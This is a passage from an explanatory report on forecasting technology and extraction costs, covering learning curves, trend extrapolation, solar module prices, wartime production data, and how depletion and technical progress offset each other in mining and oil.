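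Farmer and Lafond tested both the forecasts and the error formula. They based each forecast for their 53 improving technologies on only six years of data, which allowed 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Setting θ to 0.63 removed most of the discrepancy. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match these errors, so some agreement was inevitable, though a single value had to work for 20 horizons.

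Forecast errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past cost changes used from 4 to 16, roughly as they would if each technology had a stable drift. This is a reason to use the whole record and not just the latest few years. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, however, there were signs of a bias, with costs falling slightly less than forecast.

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 of these technologies, again with six years of data and horizons of up to 20 years. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, even though it had the large advantage of using actual production figures for the later years, which nobody forecasting at the time could have known. Moore's law needed only the date. If the forecasters had also had to predict production, Wright's law might well have been less accurate than Moore's.

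Knowing future production helped so little because cumulative production grows smoothly. If yearly output grows by 10 percent on average, with typical swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production swings by only about 2 points, because each year adds a small amount to a large total. Knowing cumulative production therefore adds little to knowing the date. For a forecast that assumes business as usual, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate. A forecaster needs Wright's law if production growth is likely to slow, or to estimate how a policy that changes production would affect cost.

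The studies draw on largely the same database, so they provide much less evidence than three independent tests would.

### The energy models' record on solar

In 2010, the main alternative to extending the solar trend was using large models of energy and the economy. The average of the 2,905 projections that Way and colleagues examined, compounded over ten years, implies that the cost of solar systems would fall by 23 percent. The cost actually fell by about 80 percent.

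Someone who had assumed an annual fall of 10 percent, the long-run rate for modules, would have forecast a total fall of 65 percent, which is also too small but far closer. This comparison makes the trend look slightly more accurate than it would have been, because the 10 percent figure includes some of the steep falls after 2010, and a forecaster at the time would have fitted a slower decline. Still, Way and colleagues report that a forecast for 2020 published in 2010, using a plain version of Wright's law, was far more accurate than any of the model projections made at the time.

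Many of the models also contained Wright's law, but their builders had added limits on how fast solar could spread and floors below which its cost could not fall. Without such limits, a model that minimises the cost of the energy system and includes future cost declines will add solar plants faster than anyone could build them. The modellers had little evidence for where to set the limits, however, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The same models were more accurate for fossil fuels and other mature technologies, whose costs were not changing much.

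Solar costs kept falling after 2020. According to pv magazine, building a large solar plant cost an average of $691 per kilowatt in 2024, 87 percent less than in 2010. That is an average fall of nearly 14 percent a year.

Trend extrapolation can also be too optimistic. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (expected error range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents). The renewable energy agency IRENA (2026) puts the 2025 average for new large plants at 4.4 cents, between the two forecasts. But large plants' electricity typically costs about two-thirds as much as that from household systems, so household solar probably costs more than forecast, though it remains well inside the error range.

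### Forecasting production as well

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The review, last revised in December 2025, lists several studies then in progress. Two of them have since appeared and extend the method.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, provide a tested way to forecast production, which Wright's law had lacked. They fit S-curves to the spread of technologies and calculate the error, as the earlier studies did for cost. Their median forecast is that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, similar to all the useful energy people consume today. The 90 percent range is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours.

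The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. The electricity that solar supplies in a year depends mostly on how many panels people have installed, so cumulative production would differ by a similar factor. At a learning rate of 23 percent, four doublings make modules about 65 percent cheaper. Uncertainty about production could therefore change the forecast cost in 2050 by a factor of almost three, even without any shocks to cost. A forecast from Wright's law that assumes a single path for production omits this uncertainty.

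Baumgärtner and Farmer apply hindcasting to individual countries. For the non-module costs of solar plants, they compare a single worldwide forecast with separate national ones, and national learning rates with a shared one. The choice resembles the one about θ. A country's own record is more relevant but short, while pooling countries gives a steadier estimate that may fit none of them exactly.

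### Forecasts beyond 20 years

The published tests support the error formula well up to about 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond could have made 8,212 forecasts without a limit on the horizon, and including the longer ones made little difference to their results. But hardly any cost series are long enough to test a forecast 50 years ahead. Of their 53 technologies, only American milk has a record of more than 40 years, so a 50-year test could use only the milk data.

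Extending the solar forecast from 2013 to 2063 takes the formula beyond its evidence. With θ at 0.63, the median price is about half a cent a watt, and the 95 percent range runs from less than a hundredth of a cent to 50 cents. This range is very wide but probably still too narrow. The calculated chance that modules will be no cheaper than in 2013 falls from 5 percent for 2030 to 1.5 percent for 2063, so the direction of the trend appears more certain after 50 years than after 17.

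This odd result arises because the model assumes that the true drift never changes. The forecaster may not know its exact value, but another few decades of the same drift will eventually outweigh almost any run of unfavorable shocks. The model does not allow for the trend ending, for example because the glass and metal in a module do not get cheaper. This omission caused limited error over 20 years in the hindcasts, which included some technologies whose trends broke. A trend has far more time to break over 50 years, and there is no comparable record of how often that happens.

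The range the formula gives for 50 years ahead is therefore best treated as a minimum. A forecaster who needs a figure that far ahead can use the formula for the first 20 years and then calculate cases in which the decline continues, slows by half or stops. For solar modules, the median forecast from 2013 is 11 cents for 2033. For 2063, it is half a cent if the decline continues, 2.5 cents if it slows by half and 11 cents if it stops.

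## Judging whether a past trend is a reason to expect more of it

The error formula estimates how far off a forecast will be if the trend continues, but not whether the trend will continue. Forecasters usually justify assuming that it will by pointing to similar trends that continued, to a cause that is still operating, or to how long the trend has already lasted.

### The record of similar series

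The best evidence that falling costs keep falling comes from hindcasts by Farmer and Lafond, which cover 53 products and leave out 13 others that showed no clear improvement. Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were getting cheaper, so they included a product only if a series with no trend would have had less than a 10 percent chance of showing as clear a fall in cost.

This selection makes falling trends look more persistent than they are, because the test used each product's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts then forecast. Suppose 100 products get cheaper for ten years, then 60 keep getting cheaper and 40 climb back to their starting cost. Someone who extended every trend in the tenth year would be wrong about 40. Someone who looked back later and kept only the products with a clear overall fall would drop most of those 40 and conclude that trends nearly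 always persist. Farmer and Lafond found that their results held up when they removed half of the technologies at random, but that check can't reveal this problem, because the remaining technologies had all passed the same selection.

Dropping the 13 products probably has a modest effect. They are only a fifth of the total, and not all of them had a falling trend that broke. Nuclear electricity became more expensive over the period recorded, while the cost of Brazilian ethanol fell by about 5 percent a year but too erratically to pass the test. Putting all 13 back lowers the median yearly fall in cost from about 7 percent to 6.

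The contents of the database are a bigger worry. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly because the data were available, and 39 of the 53 are chemicals, a category in which they include metals. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the oil shock of 1973 raised the cost of making plastics. The crude oil record has a suspiciously small typical yearly swing of 7 percent, so it almost certainly leaves out the price jumps of the 1970s. The database therefore offers little evidence of how a falling cost behaves when a raw material becomes scarce, and Farmer and Lafond warn that scarcity could add trends and fluctuations to some of their series.

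Aluminium and titanium still got cheaper, although both start as ore. Much of their cost comes from turning ore into metal, a manufacturing process that engineers can improve. The database has two records for magnesium. The 40-year record shows its cost falling by about 4 percent a year and passed, while the 19-year record shows no fall and failed. Whether a product passes therefore depends partly on whose figures the forecaster uses.

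### A cause that is still at work

A forecaster who knows why a cost has been falling can check whether the reason still applies. The cost may have fallen through learning by doing, in which producers improve by making the product. Psychologists have found, for example, that people roll cigars faster with practice. It may also have fallen through economies of scale, in which a larger plant spreads the cost of its equipment and managers over more units. A third possible reason is research, which can make a product cheaper before anyone sells it.

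These causes weaken at different times. Learning slows when production stops growing quickly, scale stops helping once plants reach their most useful size, and research depends on money and ideas. But it is hard to tell from a cost record which of them lowered costs. An early study of the Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War, attributed most of the savings in labour to learning. Later work with better data on machinery found that the yards had also invested heavily in equipment, and that the first study had greatly overstated the effect of learning.

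Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows that the usual way of fitting Wright's law tends to make this mistake. Suppose that cost falls by a fraction *h* each year however much anyone produces, perhaps because of inventions in other industries. It also falls through experience, with a true exponent *b* (the exponent in Wright's law without its minus sign). If cumulative production grows by *g* a year, the yearly fall in cost is

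p = h + bg

Lower prices also lead people to buy more, so growth in production depends on the fall in cost:

g = z + εp

Here *z* is the growth in demand that would occur at a constant price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A forecaster who plots cost against cumulative production measures the ratio of *p* to *g*. Solving the two equations gives

fitted exponent = (h + bz) / (z + εh)

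Nordhaus takes a typical industry in which demand grows by 4 percent a year on its own, technology improves by 1 percent a year on its own, and ε is 1. If nobody learns anything from production, the true exponent *b* is zero, but the fitted exponent is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13 percent. If *b* is 0.25, the fitted exponent is 0.4, so a learning rate of 16 percent is estimated as 24 percent. The bias is upward whenever *b* times ε is less than 1, which for a *b* of 0.25 means any ε below 4.

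The bias does not distort a forecast in which production keeps growing at its old rate, because the fitted exponent then reproduces the past rate of cost decline exactly. The forecast can be wrong if production growth changes. In the industry with no learning, a government that used subsidies to double cumulative production would expect costs to fall by 13 percent, but the doubling would not reduce them at all. If growth slowed instead, the fitted law would wrongly predict that costs would fall more slowly. Nordhaus is most concerned about energy models that pick the cheapest mix of technologies, since they will favour whichever technology has the most exaggerated learning rate.

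Adding a time trend to the equation usually fails to separate the effect of experience from that of time, because cumulative production grows too smoothly to tell which one brought the cost down. Nordhaus tried it on American business as a whole from 1948 to 2007. The exponent was 0.28 without a time trend and 2.15 with one. The second figure implies that experience raised productivity by about 8 percent a year while something else lowered it by about 7 percent, which is implausible. Across 34 separate industries, the estimates with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated.

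### What happened to costs in the Second World War

To separate the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time, researchers need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American war production. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and by March 1942 the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and omitted price. Orders fell when needs changed. Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, went into production in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output dropped sharply the following spring. The hours of labour per car kept falling throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

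Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated the effect of experience in each, with and without a time trend. The table shows their exponents as learning rates.

| Wartime data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of munitions (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 60% |
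| Contract prices (7 purchasing branches) | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The learning rate drops in every row once time is included, as expected from Nordhaus's argument, but not to zero. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress made roughly similar contributions. Monthly output had almost no effect once the other two were in the equation, so economies of scale from running a plant faster seem to have been small.

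The third row is the weakest because it rests on seven series, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had no product-level figures for research, so savings from research could be attributed to either experience or time. They had to estimate each product's prewar output, although they think no plausible estimate would raise the share due to time above about 70 percent. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, whereas solar manufacturers keep changing theirs.

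With that caution, a useful middle case between Moore's law and Wright's is to attribute half of the past cost decline to experience and half to time. In the earlier example of a 20-year slowdown in solar production growth, modules would then become 80 percent cheaper, compared with 91 percent under Moore's law and 53 percent under Wright's. The even split also lowers the expected return on a subsidy, because a doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost by 12 percent instead of the 23 percent expected under Wright's law.

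### Duration as the only evidence

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026) proposes that a forecaster who has no comparable series and doesn't know what is causing a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The essay responds to people who dismiss forecasts of AI progress by pointing out that all exponential growth eventually flattens into an S-curve, or sigmoid. Alexander agrees that it does, but a forecaster can't tell from this when the flattening will happen.

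The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster has come upon the trend at a random point in its life. There is then an even chance that the trend is still in its first half, in which case it has at least as long left as it has already run. More generally, for a trend that has lasted *t* years,

chance of lasting at least another *s* years = t / (t + s)

Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If it erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86 percent chance of another eruption within the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is less than one in 800 million. The estimate "about as long again" is the median of the distribution. The mean is infinite, so it is no use for planning.

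The formula gives a rough estimate of how likely a trend is to break over 50 years, which the hindcasts do not provide. If the record starts in 1980, solar module prices had been falling for 33 years by 2013, and the decline has a 40 percent chance of continuing unbroken to 2063. Starting the record in 1956 raises that to 53 percent. A forecaster could use these figures to weight the case in which the decline continues against the cases in which it slows or stops. However, the figures depend on the choice of start date, and on the forecaster not having picked the trend because it was unusually long or because people had begun to doubt it.

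Alexander supports the rule with cases in which experts called the end of a trend too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that birth rates would soon level off in countries where they kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual energy report, repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. The third case is a forecast from early 2026 that one measure of AI capability would flatten. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases show that people can call the end of a trend too early, but not how often they do.

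Extending past trends in transatlantic travel times can give predictions that are too slow or too fast. According to *Ruthless Extrapolation*, a post on the blog Do the Math, crossing times by ship fell by 1.2 percent a year for a few hundred years. Extending that trend to 2012 gives a crossing of 37 hours, which is too fast for any ship but slower than any airliner. Extending the aeroplane's much faster rate of improvement gives 19 minutes, but the record has stayed at a little over three hours since Concorde, which airlines retired because it cost too much to run.

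The trend ended sooner for ordinary airliners. Vaclav Smil calculates in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that the speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6 percent a year from 1900 to 1958, and that later jets have cruised barely faster than the Boeing 707 of that year. A forecaster who applied the duration rule in 1958 would have given speed an even chance of continuing to rise until 2016. The rule also gave a 15 percent chance that the trend would end within ten years, so a single failure does not refute it. But an engineer who knew how air resistance climbs near the speed of sound would have made a much better forecast.

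Smil's main complaint is that the success of microchips has given people inflated expectations of everything else. American corn yields have risen by about 2 percent a year since 1950. The light per watt from indoor lamps rose by 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 2010. Smil puts most improvements, in cost as well as performance, between 1.5 and 3 percent a year. That is well below the median of 6 or 7 percent in Farmer and Lafond's data, partly because Smil mostly measures physical efficiency, which has a limit, and partly because their database contains many young chemical products. For a mature product with no cost record of its own, Smil's range is the safer starting point. The choice matters because a cost falling by 2 percent a year drops 45 percent in 30 years, while one falling at solar's 10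 percent drops 96 percent.

Tilton is more sceptical, arguing that extending the trend in a mineral's price or extraction cost works only if the underlying factors and the way they interact stay the same, or if any changes happen to cancel out. Tilton therefore credits such a forecast's success more to luck than to foresight. This seems too harsh for manufactured goods, because Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, which luck would not explain. But it is a fair warning for minerals. A mineral's price may be flat only because, for example, depletion adds 3 percent a year to cost while better technology removes 3 percent. If technology then removes only 2 percent a year, the price will be about a third higher after 30 years, and a mineral whose price had shown no trend will be getting steadily scarcer. The same one-point slowdown in solar would cause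 a similar proportional error, but modules would still become 94 percent cheaper.

### Testing a trend against histories that did not happen

Tilton's condition is hard to check when nobody knows what the underlying factors are. For such cases, Stuart Armstrong's *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* suggests testing the model by imagining plausible alternative histories. In one kind, the past data stay the same but the outcome changes. In the other, the past data change, which changes the forecast, but the outcome stays the same. If either kind is easy to imagine, something outside the model determines the outcome.

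Armstrong applies this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which uses the intervals between the arrival of hunting, farming and industry to forecast the next surge in economic growth. The model fails because better wild crops could have led people to start farming thousands of years earlier, which would change the forecast without making the technology behind the next surge any easier to build.

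Moore's law does much better on this test. Intel might have gone bankrupt early, or nobody might have thought of some important use for computers, but it isn't clear to Armstrong that either would have stopped chips from improving. Many firms were pursuing the same goal by different routes, so the trend didn't depend on any one of them. But Armstrong admits that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law, and this shows a weakness in the test, since a trend can pass because it is robust or because it is poorly understood. It is easier to imagine a different history of farming partly because people know more about what farming needs. The trend in chip costs also passes more easily when extended ten years than fifty, because the record so far would look the same whether the physical limit to shrinking transistors is near or far off.

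Past oil output doesn't show how much oil is left in the ground. If the fields still undrilled in 1970 had held half as much oil, output up to 1970 would have been the same, and so would the extrapolation from it, but later output would have been very different. If the original amount of oil had been the same but electric cars had beaten petrol cars in 1910, output would have grown more slowly and the extrapolation would be lower, even though more oil would remain to be pumped.

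One reader of Armstrong's post objected that Moore's law looks robust only because it has about 25 observations, while Hanson's model has four. Oil is a good counterexample, because it has well over a century of yearly output figures and still fails the test. Armstrong expects a model that survives the test to improve, because its defenders have to state what they had assumed. For oil, the missing assumption is how much producers can eventually recover.

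### Questions that a finite stock adds

How strongly similar past trends support a mineral forecast depends on how much of the available resource had been used up during those trends. *Ruthless Extrapolation* describes the Kennecott copper mines in Alaska, which began production in 1911 with ore that was up to 70 percent copper. Output peaked in 1916, and the mines were exhausted by 1938. The world's copper industry outlived them because companies opened other mines. Since the industry could always move to new deposits during its long record of growth, that record is much weaker evidence about an industry that is running short of them.

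If the claimed cause is learning by doing, future cost reductions depend on how many more doublings of cumulative production the stock allows. Each doubling requires as much material as all earlier production combined. When producers have extracted a tenth of a stock, only 3.3 doublings remain, so at a learning rate of 20 percent, further experience can cut the cost by at most about 52 percent, even if the last deposits are as good as the first. Progress that comes with time has no such cap, so the wartime split between the effects of experience and time matters for mining too. Solar manufacturers face no comparable limit on the number of panels they can build.

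The duration rule is meant for trends about which the forecaster knows nothing, so it is less suitable when the size of the stock is known. The forecaster should at least check whether the stock could support the rule's median forecast. If copper output had grown by 3 percent a year for a century, the rule would give that growth an even chance of lasting another century. From a starting output of 23 million tons a year, that growth would require about 14 billion tons of copper, nearly three times the present estimate of resources. Resource estimates have already tripled since 1970, so this is possible, but the forecast depends on their tripling again.

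## Separating depletion from technical progress in extraction costs

Depletion raises the cost of extracting a mineral, and better technology lowers it. A forecaster who extends a level cost trend therefore assumes that the two effects will continue to offset each other. It is safer to measure and forecast each effect separately.

### The grade equation

The cost of a metal depends on how much it costs to handle a ton of rock and how much metal comes out of it:

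cost per ton of metal = cost per ton of rock / (grade × recovery)

Recovery is the share of the metal in the rock that the processing plant captures. Suppose a copper mine spends $30 on each ton of rock, the ore grade is 1 percent copper and the plant recovers 90 percent of it. Each ton of rock yields 9 kilograms of copper, so a ton of copper costs $3,333. For small changes, the yearly percentage change in the cost of the metal is roughly the percentage change in the cost per ton of rock, minus the percentage changes in grade and recovery.

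In this example, better trucks and crushers cut the cost of handling rock by 2 percent a year for 40 years, while recovery stays constant. The table shows the result for two rates of decline in ore grade.

| | Cost per ton of rock | Grade | Rock per ton of copper | Cost per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $30.00 | 1.00% | 111 tons | $3,333 |
| After 40 years, grade falling 1.5% a year | $13.37 | 0.55% | 203 tons | $2,719 |
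| After 40 years, grade falling 3% a year | $13.37 | 0.30% | 376 tons | $5,024 |

With the same technical progress, copper gets about 18 percent cheaper over the 40 years if ore grade declines at the slower rate, but about 1 percent more expensive each year if it declines at the faster rate.

If the annual decline in ore grade sped up from 1.5 to 3 percent after 20 years, copper would cost about $3,700 in year 40. Extending the cost trend from year 20 would have predicted $2,719. The first 20 years of cost data, however regular, would have given no sign of the change. A record of ore grades would have shown it soon after it began.

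Recovery needs separate treatment because it cannot exceed 100 percent. A plant that improves from 70 to 90 percent gets 29 percent more metal from the same rock, but after that it can gain at most another 11 percent. If better recovery explains much of a past fall in cost, that part of the trend is nearly over.

The equation is also a simplification because smelting and refining costs depend more on the amount of metal than on the amount of rock, and because depletion can raise the cost of handling each ton of rock as mines get deeper or the ore becomes harder to process. A 2008 staff paper from Australia's Productivity Commission, a government research body, describes how the lead and zinc plant at Mount Isa performed much worse during the 1980s as the metal-bearing grains in its ore became finer. The plant had to grind the rock more finely to free them. The recorded cost per ton of rock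 therefore reflects some of the effects of depletion as well as technical progress. Oil has no ore grade, but a similar equation divides the cost of a well by the number of barrels it yields.

Ore grade is also partly a choice. A company can profitably mine any rock above a break-even grade:

break-even grade = cost per ton of rock / (recovery × price per ton of metal)

At a copper price of $5,000 a ton, the example mine breaks even at 0.67 percent copper. If its cost of handling rock falls to $13.37 a ton, it breaks even at 0.30 percent. Average grades can therefore fall because equipment has improved, even if the richer ore has not run out. A higher price can also lower grades. At $10,000 a ton, the mine could work 0.33 percent ore with the old equipment. A falling grade is thus weak evidence of scarcity unless the forecaster also knows how the price and the cost of handling rock have changed.

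The balance between depletion and technical progress is less of a coincidence than it seems, since companies move to poorer ore partly because they have learned to work it. But this link does not guarantee that the next grade down will be plentiful or that the equipment to work it will arrive in time.

### Studies that measure the two forces apart

Depletion and technology are hard to separate statistically because both usually grow every year. *Technological Change, Depletion and the U.S. Petroleum Industry* (Cuddington and Moss, 1998) quotes an earlier economist's view that researchers could measure only their net effect. Cuddington and Moss tried to measure technology separately by counting new techniques as they came into widespread use, from diamond drill bits to three-dimensional seismic surveys, which map underground rock with sound waves. Working mainly from an industry study and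 trade journals, they counted 205 between 1947 and 1990. The techniques arrived unevenly, with 12 in 1972 and only one in some other years, so their number did not rise in step with the amount of oil and gas already discovered.

Cuddington and Moss then estimated how the number of techniques and the total of past discoveries affected finding cost, the amount companies spend on exploration and development per unit added to reserves. They used U.S. data from 1967 to 1990. The real finding cost of natural gas rose by 2.3 percent a year between 1970 and 1989. In a simulation with no new techniques after 1973, it rose by 22.1 percent a year.

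Over 19 years, the first rate raises the cost by about half and the second multiplies it by 44. No company would have kept finding gas at 44 times the cost, but the simulation holds discoveries at their actual level. The 22.1 percent rate therefore suggests that technology mattered a great deal, but it is a poor estimate of how fast costs would have risen. It also rests on 24 yearly observations and treats every technique as equally important. A second version of the model, in which each additional technique matters less than the last, showed no statistically significant effect.

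For oil, technology made little difference to the finding cost, which rose by 0.7 percent a year both in reality and in the simulation without new techniques. The estimated effect of technology was not statistically significant.

Even for gas, technology offset most but not all of the depletion, and the real finding cost still rose. *Technological change and depletion in offshore oil and gas* (Managi, Opaluch and colleagues, 2004) counts Cuddington and Moss among the studies in which technology offset depletion, and contrasts it with work by Cleveland and Kaufmann, who found that depletion had outweighed technology in American gas exploration between 1943 and 1991. The two studies' net results for gas differ less than that contrast implies.

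In American oil, new technology later reduced costs by more than depletion raised them. *Resource Depletion and Technical Change* (Fagan, 1997) analysed the finding costs of 27 large oil producers from 1977 to 1994. According to Managi and colleagues' summary of the results, depletion alone would have raised the cost by 12 percent a year, and the effect of technology was smaller than that of depletion until 1989 and larger afterwards. *Changing Productivity in U.S. Petroleum Exploration and Development* (Bohi, 1998) likewise attributes a dramatic fall in costs over the preceding decade mainly to new technology.

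Managi and colleagues' own study has the most detailed data, covering 933 oil and gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico between 1947 and 1998. They compare fields of the same age, such as one opened in 1970 and one opened in 1980, each after ten years of operation. Output from a field rises, peaks and then declines for many years, so comparing an old field with a new one in the same year would reveal little about technology.

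They calculate productivity in two ways. The first ignores differences in quality between fields, so it measures the net effect of depletion and technology. The second adjusts for field size, water depth, rock porosity and how much companies have already extracted from the Gulf, so it measures technical progress alone. Dividing the first result by the second gives the effect of depletion.

Net productivity in the Gulf fell by about 17 percent between 1947 and 1970, barely changed until about 1982, and then rose by more than 33 percent. In the early 1980s, people in the industry called the Gulf the "Dead Sea". Growth over the whole period averaged 0.2 percent a year, which does not describe any of the three phases. At first, productivity suffered most because companies had to move to smaller fields. By the end, water depth reduced it most, although the deep fields were also larger and very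 productive.

Exploration in the same waters showed a similar pattern. *Technological change and petroleum exploration in the Gulf of Mexico* (Managi, Opaluch and colleagues, 2003) found that depletion outweighed technological progress in the first two decades, but that technology offset depletion over the full 50 years.

Lindholt (2015), in *The tug-of-war between resource depletion and technological change*, studied the cost of finding and developing oil in eight regions of the world from 1981 to 2009, measuring technology by past research spending and depletion by past production. Lindholt found that technology more than offset depletion in almost all the regions until around the mid-1990s, but that depletion outweighed technology over the last decade of the data.

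That last decade included an oil boom, when rigs and crews became expensive, so some of what looks like depletion may be the effect of those higher prices. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of technology. Cuddington and Moss point out that much research fails, successful ideas can take decades to spread, and some of the oil industry's best tools came from other industries.

Still, the balance between depletion and technical progress shifted within a few decades in both the Gulf and global studies, and that matters more to a forecaster than which force was ahead. Net productivity in the Gulf fell by 0.8 percent a year between 1947 and 1970, then rose by 2.1 percent a year in the last 15 years of the study. If either rate could prevail for the next 20 years, with wages and equipment prices unchanged, the cost of a barrel could end up anywhere from 34 percent lower to 17 percent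 higher. This range is based on one region's history and doesn't include yearly shocks.

### Thirty years of Australian mining

In Australian mining, declining deposit quality offset almost all other productivity growth between 1974–75 and 2006–07. The Productivity Commission found that the industry's multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 0.01 percent a year over this period. The Commission then built an index of deposit quality from ore grades, the share of mined coal that was good enough to sell, and the rate at which oil and gas flowed from their fields. With the effect of declining quality removed, productivity grew by 2.5 percent a year.

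At that rate, miners would have produced about 2.2 times as much from the same labour and capital by the end of the period if deposits had not become poorer. Open-cut mining, larger machines and automation contributed to this gain, but the poorer deposits offset all of it.

The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. Topp and Kulys (2013), in *On productivity*, compare this estimate with two others. Zheng's covers the same years and puts productivity growth without depletion at 1.15 percent a year, less than half the Commission's figure. Loughton's covers 1985–86 to 2009–10 and puts it at 2.05 percent, compared with a measured fall of 0.15 percent. A forecaster who borrows a depletion rate from Australian mining should therefore try values from about 1 to 2.5 percentage points a year. The effect of greater depth or remoteness, which the Commission lacked the data to include,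 remains unsettled.

Shorter periods are even harder to interpret. Mining productivity fell by 24 percent between 2000–01 and 2006–07. The Commission attributes about a third of that to investment in new mines that were not yet producing fully. Declining deposit quality alone would have lowered productivity by about as much as the whole decline, while other improvements raised it by 8 percent. But metal prices rose steeply in those years, and high prices make poor ore worth mining. Some of the decline in quality could therefore reverse when prices drop, unlike a decline caused by running out of good ore.

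### Cost-supply curves and Rogner's model

A forecaster with estimates for many deposits can show depletion and technology on one chart, called a cost-supply curve. The curve ranks deposits from the cheapest to the most expensive, with the total quantity available on the horizontal axis and the cost of the next unit on the vertical axis. In the potato field, the curve would start with the shallow potatoes near the gate and end with the deep ones in the far corner. Depletion moves the neighbour to the right along the curve, and a better fork lowers the curve.

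Oil Review Middle East's *Onshore Middle East cheapest source of new oil production* reports average break-even prices for new oil projects, calculated by the consultancy Rystad Energy: $27 a barrel on land in the Middle East, $37 in shallow seas, $43 in deep water, $45 for North American shale and $57 for oil sands. Rystad Energy's *Shale project economics still reign supreme* estimates from the supply curve that meeting demand of 105 million barrels a day in 2030 would require an oil price of about $55 a barrel.

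These figures are the prices at which projects break even, so they differ slightly from extraction cost as defined here. Producers also do not always follow the order of the curve. Some of the cheapest oil belongs to members of the OPEC cartel, which have often held back output while companies elsewhere drilled more expensive wells.

Hans-Holger Rogner's 1997 model ranks all the oil, gas and coal that geologists think exists by extraction cost. It then lowers the whole cost curve by a fixed percentage each year, about 1 percent in the original, on the assumption that producers keep learning whatever the market price. At 1 percent a year, a deposit that costs $100 a barrel to extract today would cost $37 in a century. The model includes depletion, since producers still move along the curve to costlier deposits, but it assumes that technology will improve at a steady pace even for kinds of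 deposit that nobody has yet worked.

Many models that climate researchers use to project energy costs take their fossil fuel supply from versions of this curve. In *Evaluating the Learning-by-Doing Theory of Long-Run Oil, Gas, and Coal Economics*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) varied the assumed annual change in costs from a 1 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. This changed the amount of oil that would be cheaper than a low-emission alternative at $120 a barrel by the equivalent of 1,800 billion tons of carbon dioxide, roughly half a century of the world's fossil fuel emissions.

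They then tested the rate against the upstream costs that major American energy companies had reported to the government. Upstream cost is the cost of exploring for, developing and producing a barrel of oil or the equivalent amount of gas.

| Period | Yearly change in upstream cost |
|---|---|
| Rogner's assumption | −1% |
| 1988–1996 | −1.1% |
| 1978–1988 | +0.9% |
| 1988–1998 | +0.5% |
| 1998–2008 | +9.6% |
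| 1978–2008 | +3.6% |

In the years just before Rogner published, costs were falling at almost exactly the assumed rate of 1 percent a year. The assumption failed because that trend did not last. Had costs kept falling at that rate from 1988, they would have gone from $24.50 a barrel to $20 by 2008. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi calculate that this path would have underestimated actual costs by an average of 60 percent. The corresponding oil price for 2000 to 2008 would have been $26 a barrel, while the actual price averaged $60. Rogner had warned that the rate "may well prove too conservative (or too optimistic)".

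Ritchie and Dowlatabadi label the oil price as being in constant dollars but do not label the costs that way. If the costs include general inflation, which averaged 3 to 4 percent a year in the United States over those decades, the rise of 3.6 percent a year may be almost no rise in real terms. But the increase of 9.6 percent a year after 1998 is too large for inflation to explain, so the steady decline ended either way.

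The second caution is that costs follow the oil price. In a boom, rigs and skilled crews become scarce and more expensive, and companies approve expensive projects they would otherwise reject. In a slump the opposite happens, and costs fall even without technical progress. The record ends at the top of a boom, just before most of the growth in American shale oil, so it probably exaggerates the long-run rise in costs. It is still strong evidence against a steady decline of 1 percent a year, though it does little to support any particular rate of depletion.

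Separating operating costs from spending on exploration and new capacity helps a little. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi find that operating costs respond little to the oil price and fell steadily for much of the 1990s, roughly as a learning model would predict. Spending on exploration and new capacity does not fit the model at all. Development spending alone rose from $7.50 a barrel in the mid-1990s to $36.50 in the mid-2000s. They accept steady learning as a fair model of operating costs, but this seems too generous, because the cost of lifting oil and gas from developed fields fell by 5.5 percent a year in the 1990s, rose by 9 percent a year in the following decade, and was higher in 2009 than in 1980.

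Gains from access to new regions, such as a rich oil province, can also be mistaken for rapid learning. In Nordhaus's example of bias, where the true exponent is 0.25, adding a gain of 1 percent a year from better geology raises the fitted exponent from 0.4 to 0.5.

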